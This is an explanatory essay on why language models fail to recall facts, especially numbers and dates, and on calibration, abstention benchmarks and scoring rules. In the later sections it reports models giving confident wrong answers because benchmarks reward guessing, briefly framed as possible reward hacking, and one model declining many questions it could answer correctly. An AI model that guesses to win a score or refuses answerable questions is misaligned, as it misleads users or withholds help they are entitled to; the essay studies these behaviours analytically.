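Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. They trained small models on made-up facts, showing most of them in both orders but the test facts in only one. Ordinary next-token training gave almost no correct reversed answers. Two versions of a method in which the models also had to fill in hidden words gave 45% and 86% correct answers on invented celebrities. But accuracy fell to zero if training never required the models to predict the name that came first in the sentence. The activations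 for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart.

These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5's training text probably contains many Wikipedia facts in both orders. But if large models work the same way, some of the errors WikiProfile classifies as recall failures are failures to encode a fact in one direction. The test can't distinguish the two, because both of its encoding questions follow the order of the article.

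### Why thinking helps with simple questions

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Elsewhere, Calderon and colleagues give 20% as the upper limit for unencoded facts, which fits their detailed results better. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, so its recovery rate for those facts is very uncertain.

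Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

None of these questions needs several steps of logic, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Models trained to think became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. This suggests that thinking does more than vary the answers and give a model more chances to be right by luck. Gemma 3 models, which were only told to think step by step, more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent, so the benefit may depend on training.

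*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with WikiProfile, finds two explanations for why reasoning helps models recall facts. One is that the model seems to use the extra tokens for computation even when the words mean nothing. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on 1,000 difficult factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which results got worse.

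The content of the reasoning also matters, apparently because recalling related facts makes the missing one easier to recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given the other kings from that list. When it was given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

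The related facts can be false, however. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning texts per question. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. Hard questions could cause errors in both the facts and the final answer, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

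Models also don't automatically use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did better on factual questions when prompted to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming.

### Would specialist or recent facts give the same result?

WikiProfile uses facts that models are especially likely to have encoded, because training data usually contains Wikipedia and copies of its articles. The researchers also dropped a fact if a search-based check of its questions produced several possible answers, which probably removed some poorly documented subjects. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page may have more copies online than a local court's procedural rules. Badhe and colleagues note that some specialist knowledge consists of practical routines, such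 as diagnostic workflows, that people seldom write down. Models could fail to encode such knowledge much more often.

WikiProfile can't show whether recent facts were never learned or just not recalled either, because it deliberately excludes facts that may change. For facts from after a model's effective cutoff, results on Qian and colleagues' economic questions already suggested that the knowledge was missing rather than not recalled. All 13 models tested in WikiProfile are also older than the leading models of autumn 2026.

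A model may also complete a sentence correctly without having the fact in its weights. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced a sentence-completion test on the stated assumption that models which rank the right word highly have more factual knowledge. But *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) cites research showing that correct completions can come from superficial cues, including people's names. For example, a model might write "Rome" after an Italian-sounding name and "was born in" without having learned anything about that person.

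Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess. In their instructions, for example, they reject "South Africa" as the ending to a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. But they rate "tennis player" as an excellent test item after "Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional", although tennis is a fairly obvious guess.

Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so simple guesses probably can't explain most of the 95% to 98% measured for the leading models. But stronger models guess better, and the roughly 100 words before each gap may give them clues. Having a model complete passages about facts from after its training data ends would show how many it can guess.

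### What each diagnosis calls for

An encoding failure, where the model never learned the fact, calls for more training text, a larger model, or an outside document that supplies the fact. Letting the model think longer is unlikely to help much and may encourage it to guess.

For recall failures, *Beyond Reasoning* describes a method that rewards a model for the rare correct answers among its own samples until they become its usual answers. This can't work for a fact that never appears in the samples, so sampling repeatedly beforehand gives a rough idea of whether the method could succeed. For reversed questions, Golovneva and colleagues propose training models on text in both its original and reversed word order, keeping names intact. This also addresses the possibility that the model never stored the reverse link.

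If a model recalls a fact only with thinking, the simplest remedy is to switch thinking on, though this takes more computation. Choosing among several reasoning texts could improve the results further. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% by keeping only the texts that stated facts and got them all right. This method requires checking the facts, which they did with web search.

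When a model answers correctly about a fact it has not encoded, it may have inferred or guessed the answer, so the answer is less reliable and needs checking.

A developer who wants to improve a model's knowledge of medicine or law would first have to find out whether its errors in that field usually involve facts it never learned or facts it learned but fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues designed their automated method to work on other collections of text, and profiling a leading model on WikiProfile costs about $500.

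## Are exact numbers and dates harder than other facts, and why?

Language models have a reputation for getting numbers and dates wrong more often than names and places. Checking this requires error rates for each type of answer, measured on subjects that are about equally well known, and few researchers have published them.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short closed-book questions. The answer is a date for 32.8% of them, a person for 24.1%, a number for 15.3% and a place for 9.9%. The paper gives each model's overall score but no scores by type of answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cleaned up the set and cut it to 1,000 questions, doesn't give scores by type either. The research institute Epoch AI has a page about the smaller set, also titled *SimpleQA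 Verified*, which lists 22% of the answers as dates and 19% as numbers.

SimpleQA's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so the many dates in the set may be a sign that models find dates hard. The writers may also have liked dates because such questions are quick to write and have a single correct answer. For example, 119 of the questions ask for the founding date of a municipality in Colombia.

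This selection also makes SimpleQA a poor test of whether some types of answer are harder than others. It removed easy questions whether the answer was a date or a name, and Haas and colleagues then favoured the hardest questions within each type. So any difference in difficulty between the types is probably smaller in these sets than in ordinary use.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that, on Japanese quiz questions, all the models had relatively low accuracy when the answer was a numeral, and that such questions were harder for the models than for people. The human comparison makes it less likely that the numerical questions were simply more difficult. However, the models included GPT-4o and Swallow 70B, which are now old, and numerals in a quiz may concern more obscure matters than names do.

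*Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) also reports that ChatGPT's false statements about people were mainly about numbers and dates, such as dates of birth and death. Its false statements about places were mostly about figures such as elevation, population and area, while it did better on the country or the type of place.

### Seven thousand contradicted statements

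In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to list everything they knew about 500 random Wikipedia subjects, in short statements such as "Robbie Ryan, birthDate, 1977". Another model, Gemma 4 26B, compared a sample of 100,000 statements with Wikipedia and other web pages, and judged that these sources contradicted 7.0% of them.

The sources most often contradicted statements about what kind of thing the subject is and where it is located. Dates of birth and death came next, followed by countries, nationalities and birthplaces.

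These are counts of errors, though, and the paper gives no error rate for each kind of statement. The prompt required at least one statement of what kind of thing each subject is, whereas only people have birthdays. Suppose a model makes 500 statements about what kind of thing a subject is, of which 25 are wrong, and 100 about birthdays, of which 15 are wrong. The first group has more errors, but its error rate is 5%, compared with 15% for birthdays.

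Some details of the method also lower the count for dates. The list has separate entries for "birthDate" and "dateOfBirth", which mean the same thing, and the models could leave out any date they were unsure of. In a related test, GPT-5.4 gave no statements for 32 of 100 people, more than in any other category. In a small check, Gemma's judgements agreed with human ones only 83% of the time.

In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), all eight models tested failed the same 124 questions. Of these, 32 required a date or a quantity and 64 concerned obscure facts. We can't tell which kind was harder without knowing how many questions of each kind the models got right.

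On this evidence, numbers and dates are probably harder than most other facts, but nobody seems to have measured how much harder they are for the leading models of 2026. A better test would compare models' accuracy on the birthday, birthplace and occupation of the same people, so that differences in fame couldn't explain differences in accuracy.

### Why a wrong digit is easy to write

A model writes a number one token at a time, and a token may hold one digit or several. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the day, month and year right, it would get the whole date right only 73% of the time. Names also consist of several tokens, but the start of a name usually narrows down the rest, and hardly anything except "ron" can follow "Emmanuel Mac". A day such as "14" doesn't narrow down the month, because every month has a 14th.

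A model can also learn only part of a date. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, one model gave the ice hockey player Mikhail Pashnin's birthday as 11 May 1986. The day and month were right, but the correct year was 1989. A random guess would get both the day and month right only about once in 365 tries, so the model had probably learned them. Similarly, models often cite a real paper with the wrong year.

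*Date Fragments* (2025) examined whether the way dates are split into tokens affects accuracy. The six models did much better on dates with separators than on dates written as a single string of digits. But Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5 split dates relatively little and still did worse than the others, with accuracy falling below 40%. Differences in the models' size and training may hide the effect of splitting. The dates were also in the prompt, so the test measures how well models read dates more than how well they remember them.

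The training penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, so a near miss gets no credit. If the correct year is 1970 and takes up a single token, a model that gives it a probability of 0.1 receives the same penalty whether most of the remaining probability is on 1971 or 1470.

A slightly wrong number or date is also hard to spot. According to Wikipedia, the cinematographer Robbie Ryan was born in 1970, but a sentence that said 1977 would read just as well. A wrong birthplace is more likely to clash with something else in the text, such as the person's nationality.

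Finally, related facts seldom determine an exact number. Someone who knows a footballer's name and first club can often guess his country, but not his birthday. Rough figures are easier to infer. A village probably has a few hundred or a few thousand inhabitants, and a painter whose first exhibition was in 1890 was probably born between 1850 and 1870. A model that never learned a number may therefore approximate it well but still get the exact figure wrong.

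### If a fifth of birthdays appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to derive a minimum error rate for facts that nobody can infer. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model, which has only been pretrained, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

1. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty famous people appear ten times each, and 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, in this case 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%.

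2. Take away one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person. It now resembles a new question for a model trained on the other 999 statements, so about 20% of new questions should concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This way of estimating what is missing from a sample goes back to Alan Turing.

3. The text gives no clue to an unseen person's birthday, so any date the model gives has only about one chance in 365 of being right.

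4. The model could say that it doesn't know, but pretraining makes it imitate text that usually gives a date at this point.

The 20% is a share of statements. The share of people who appear only once can be very different, and in this example it is 71% (200 of 280). The argument also holds if the model memorises all 280 birthdays, because it could still get the birthdays of people it had never seen wrong.

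The formal version gives a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by taking the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E and comparing their total probability under the model with that in the training data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would usually have a large δ, so the formula would be consistent with it making no errors.

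With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million statements but 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 statements the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. The "about 20%" therefore applies only to very large collections of text. For these it is nearly exact, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate very close to the singleton rate.

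The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that every answer is random and independent of the others. It also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text has mistakes or states facts in several ways, but they say that these errors are inevitable only for base models. Developers can train a finished model to decline such questions, which makes δ larger.

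The argument applies as much to other arbitrary facts, such as dissertation titles, as it does to dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three got it wrong. The argument helps explain why facts that follow no pattern are difficult, but it doesn't show that dates are harder than equally arbitrary names.

### Too many ones

Individual birthdays follow no pattern, but numbers in general do. They begin with small digits more often than with large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that the first digit is d:

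P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers and 9 in 4.6%. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) investigated whether this pattern leads models to make errors, and found that the digits in a collection of training text for the open OLMo models closely follow the law.

They then built seven sets of more than 1,000 calculations, such as multiplying two numbers or finding the next term of a sequence. They balanced the answers so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. They tested six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. All six wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up over 12% of the digits instead of the expected 10%.

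The researchers also identified the first digit at which each wrong answer differed from the correct one. In Mistral 7B's answers, these digits were small even more often, and closely followed Benford's law. But the researchers describe balancing the digits across whole answers, which doesn't guarantee that they were balanced at each position. If correct answers often began with 1 or 2, some of this result could come from models guessing first digits of a plausible size.

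Shao and colleagues tested whether the bias causes errors. Whenever a model wrote a digit, they switched off the 0.01% of its neurons (individual units) that most strongly favoured the digit 1. Across the 16 combinations of four models and four kinds of problem, this corrected 0.2% to 5.1% of all answers. Accuracy changed by −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points.

For Qwen2.5-7B on equations, for example, the change corrected 5.05% of answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must have turned about 4.4% of answers from right to wrong. Disturbing a model in almost any way will fix some errors and cause others, so switching off the same number of random neurons would be a useful comparison. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias.

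None of the seven sets tests memory, so they don't show whether a model that writes too many ones in calculations also does so when recalling a town's population. Researchers could find out by collecting wrong answers to factual questions and comparing their first digits with those of the correct answers.

### Four answers to the same question

How often a model gets numbers wrong depends on how close an answer has to be. Suppose the correct value is 24.8 and four models answer 25, 24.6, 28.0 and 248. Their relative error is the distance from the correct value divided by the correct value:

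relative error = |answer − correct value| ÷ |correct value|

| Answer | Relative error | Exact match | Within 1% | Within 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8% | no | yes | yes |
| 24.6 | 0.8% | no | yes | yes |
| 28.0 | 12.9% | no | no | yes |
| 248 | 900% | no | no | no |

The same four answers are 0%, 50% or 75% correct, depending on the tolerance. Plotting accuracy against tolerance for a large set of questions is more informative. If the curve rises steeply just above zero tolerance, many answers were rounded or came from slightly different sources. If it hardly rises until the tolerance is very wide, the model was mostly guessing or making a larger mistake.

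SimpleQA's original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. One model gave 2,111,532 as the number of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer was 2,111,578, so the grader marked the model's figure wrong, although it was off by only 0.002%.

Haas and colleagues accepted a range of answers for just under half of the numerical questions. Small counts, generally up to 50, still have to match exactly, while most medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1% and the largest by about 5%. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. About 200 of these had numerical answers, so if the whole gain came from them, their score rose by about ten points. A ten-point difference between numbers and names could therefore come entirely from the grading.

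Strict grading can also mark correct names wrong. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* counts "NBC" as a failure when the reference is "National Broadcasting Company". Such mismatches accounted for 18 of its 124 failed questions. The same fact can be easy or hard depending on how precise the answer must be. Most models could probably name the country that Lilongwe is in, but one SimpleQA Verified question asks for the city's longitude and accepts only values between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

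Relative error doesn't work for every number. For the year 1970, a tolerance of 1% would accept anything from 1951 to 1989. Relative error also depends on the unit if zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. Gallium melts at 29.8 °C, so an answer of 30.2 °C is off by 1.3% in degrees Celsius but 0.13% in kelvins.

For dates, counting the days or years between the answer and the truth makes more sense. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) does this for models asked to give the day, month or year of historical events. The worst answer was more than 300 years off. The full distribution of errors is more useful than an average, which would combine such answers with those that missed by a day.

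Automatic graders also make mistakes with numbers and dates. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that comparison software often treats a number in words and the same number in digits as different. It may also treat two nearby dates as the same, or reject a full date when the reference gives only the year. These errors can make models look either worse or better than they are. Converting all numbers to digits and all dates to a standard format before grading removes many of these errors.

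### Was it the right number for a different question?

Some wrong numbers are mainly errors of calculation. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model could recall both birth dates correctly and still subtract them incorrectly. Asking for the two dates separately would show whether the error was in recall or in calculation.

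Counting letters is another example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word and got the right number. The model needed a better way to work out the answer rather than a new fact.

Numerical answers can be difficult even when the prompt contains all the data. *Oolong* (2025), which tests how well models combine information from long texts, found that scores were generally lower for answers that were dates or months than for other types of answer. The gap in scores between GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano was more than four times as large for dates as for labels. The models didn't have to recall any dates from memory, so the errors came from reading the text or combining the information in it.

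*MRT at IberLEF-2025 PRESTA Task* (2025) reports a similar result for questions about tables. A system built from small Qwen models correctly answered 50% of the questions whose answer was a single number, compared with 75% to 80% for every other type. There were only 22 single-number questions, though, and the system scored 75% when the answer was a list of numbers. The difficulty may therefore have been in the calculations that the single-number questions required.

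A number can also be correct but in the wrong unit, from the wrong year or for a different definition. If a model gives the length of a 24.8-kilometre river as 15.4, the figure is probably in miles. An answer of 248 suggests a misplaced decimal point. A town's population may come from an earlier census, so that it is outdated rather than invented, or it may include suburbs that the reference leaves out. Wei and colleagues mention questions that didn't specify whether a distance between cities was by road or by air.

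Researchers can identify these mistakes by comparing each wrong answer with a short list of such alternatives. A long list would match some guesses by chance. A match is more convincing if the model makes the same substitution in many questions, or gives the right number once the question states the unit, the year and the definition.

Even then, the correct answer can depend on a convention. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India, in years and days. A model answered 1 year and 162 days, from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986. The reference answer was 1 year and 161 days, and the original grader marked the model wrong. The extra day comes from counting both the first day and the last.

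## Does a model know where it is likely to be wrong?

A model that can't recall a birthday does less harm if it declines to answer, or at least says it is unsure. Users could then check the doubtful answers and trust the rest. This works only if the model expresses doubt where it makes errors, on recent facts, obscure subjects and exact figures.

### A calibration error of zero

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Kalai and colleagues cite a strict definition by the statistician A. P. Dawid, which requires such a match at every probability. No test has enough answers to check every probability, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 80% and 90%, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

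ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 75% of them right. It gives another 400 answers with an average confidence of 50% and gets 45% of those right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

*CalibraRL* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.318 for a model answering from retrieved documents, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the model was overconfident, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

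A model's ECE for a whole test can be low even when its confidence is far off on parts of the test. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always with 70% confidence. It gets 80% of the 500 questions about older facts right and 60% of the 500 about recent facts. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, yet its confidence is ten points too low for older facts and ten points too high for recent ones. Developers often correct a model's confidence by rescaling it to match overall accuracy, but that would change nothing here because the two already match.

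Calculating the ECE separately for each slice reveals the problem if the slices are large enough. If the true accuracy is 60%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 2 points in a slice of 500 questions and about 11 points in a slice of 20.

A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but a user can't tell which answers to check. AUROC, the measure used earlier for probes, shows how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. This model would score 0.5, the same as if its confidence scores were random.

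### Six thousand questions and permission to decline

Most tests don't require a model to state its confidence, but some record whether it declines to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. Its 6,000 closed-book questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

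GPT-5 wrote, revised and filtered the questions, drawing on authoritative sources. Each has a short, exact answer that only an expert should know. One asks which version of NumPy, a Python library, first let a certain function accept an empty list. The test combines specialist subjects with exact answers, so readers can't tell from a low score which of the two caused the difficulty. It also measures little about recent facts, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first made public in 2025.

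The model is prompted to give just the answer. It is also told to make clear when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch, then gives each answer one of four grades. For example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of a type of coke is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

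The grading instructions are somewhat inconsistent about exact answers. They accept 100.2 million where the reference is 100 million, but give 28.1 million only a partial grade where the reference is 28. They also mark "1.5" as incorrect where the reference is version 1.5.0, while describing it as correct but incomplete. Some apparent errors on numbers could therefore come from the grading, as with SimpleQA.

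With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. The following table applies the formulas to two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions.

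| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 45 |
| Incorrect | 28 | 5 |
| Partially correct or abstained | 12 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% | 5 ÷ 55 = 9% |
| Net score | 32 | 40 |

Model A's hallucination rate of 70% means that when it fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one 70% of the time, not that 70% of all its answers are wrong. Model A answers more questions correctly than model B, but B more often declines when it would otherwise be wrong.

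At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and so scored zero, would have come fourth.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than correct ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It often declined to answer, but for every 100 questions it still gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 correct ones.

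### Sixty-eight per cent right and a lower score

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected some of the rest and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

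On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Readers can use the formulas to estimate some of the figures the rankings leave out.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% (estimate) | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% (estimate) | 46 |
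| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% (estimate) | 4% | below the top three |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. Its net score was 22 points lower than its accuracy, so it must have answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up about 69% of the 32 it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about nine fewer questions per 100 correctly, but gave only four or five wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but its accuracy can't have been much above 48%, or its net score would have put it in the top three.

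Claude Fable 5.1 knows the most, but its answers need more checking than Gemini 4 Carbon's. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 76% of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave were right, compared with about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The questions were deliberately difficult, and both models would probably do better on everyday ones.

Artificial Analysis publishes the results by field in charts that colour each model by how it compares with other models in the same field. The charts therefore show which model is strongest in law, but not whether models do worse in law than in medicine. Jackson and colleagues report that, at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

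A model can get the highest net score in a field by knowing more answers or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong, and the score doesn't show which it did. Comparing accuracy and hallucination rate in each field would show whether models become more cautious where they know less. But Jackson and colleagues warn that their public set of 600 questions is too small for reliable results by field, so it isn't enough for this comparison.

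### Why a guess usually pays

Models may guess because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The argument has since appeared in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini ranks above it on accuracy because it gets slightly more questions right.

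The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × L

if it answers. This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set

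L = t ÷ (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points at the 50% threshold, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at the 75% threshold. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards guesses that are more likely right than wrong.

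The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can change which model scores higher. Models A and B in the earlier example tie when the penalty is about 0.65 points. With a penalty of 0.5, A scores 46 and B scores 42.5. With a penalty of 3, A scores −24 and B scores 30. A student drafting quiz questions might prefer A, but a pharmacist checking a dose should prefer B.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested the idea by giving four models all the SimpleQA questions under two conditions. In one, each model answered once. In the other, it answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention any penalty. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, since the net score is right answers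 minus wrong answers.

| Model | One answer: right | One answer: wrong | With agreement check: right | With agreement check: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but also lowered accuracy. A developer who wanted a high accuracy ranking would have a reason not to use it.

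When the questions included the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining, so that comparison is less informative.

Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to make its best guess, so by default it had declined many questions that it could answer correctly. Qian and colleagues found something similar when they made GPT-5 answer economic questions.

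All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, they all had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

### Is the grading really to blame?

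The experiment shows that different scoring would favour more cautious models, but not how much of today's guessing comes from the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts the argument but notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to produce the fact and its incentive to answer anyway, and ran no experiment to separate them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to supply the facts in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

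*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument is clearer for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. A random choice among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, but a random guess at a birthday earns almost nothing, so the incentive to guess a birthday is weak unless the model has some idea of the answer.

The same paper describes a more direct way that grading encourages guessing. Some developers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to train models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. Any reply without the correct number earns zero reward, so declining to answer never earns more than guessing.

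Changing the reward used in training can make a model abstain more often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, the small model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

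Under this reward, a model could earn the maximum by declining every question. To prevent this, the training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Even after training, about 60% of the PopQA answers it attempted were wrong, so a better incentive reduces guessing but doesn't teach the model the facts it lacks.

At least one general ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model with 60 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 28 abstentions would gain about 0.06 index points if it answered one of the questions it skipped correctly, and lose about 0.13 if it answered wrongly. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 67%.

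Grading can't explain why errors gather in particular places, though, because the same rule usually applies to every question in a test.

### Asking, measuring or repeating

Even if a model answers every question, users and developers have three common ways to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

The simplest way to find out is to ask the model how confident it is. But the model's stated confidence is also predicted text, and training may have shaped it without making it accurate. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research showing that training on human preferences can make a model's language more overconfident. A model isn't fully reliable when it says it doesn't know, either. *CalibraRL* took questions to which a model had replied "I don't know" and looked at other attempts at the same questions. For some questions, more than half of the attempts that gave an answer were right, and for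 a few, nearly all were.

Developers can also use token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. According to OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is an old model, and multiple-choice questions are an easy case because each option has only one label. In an open answer, a model might give "NBC" and "National Broadcasting Company" a probability of 45% each. Either wording alone would look doubtful, although together they give the same answer a probability of 90%. *I-CALM* reports that earlier comparisons found both agreement and gaps between token probability and stated confidence, so one can't simply replace the other.

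The third way is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, as with the obscure birthday in the first section. This works even if a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, but every extra answer takes time and money.

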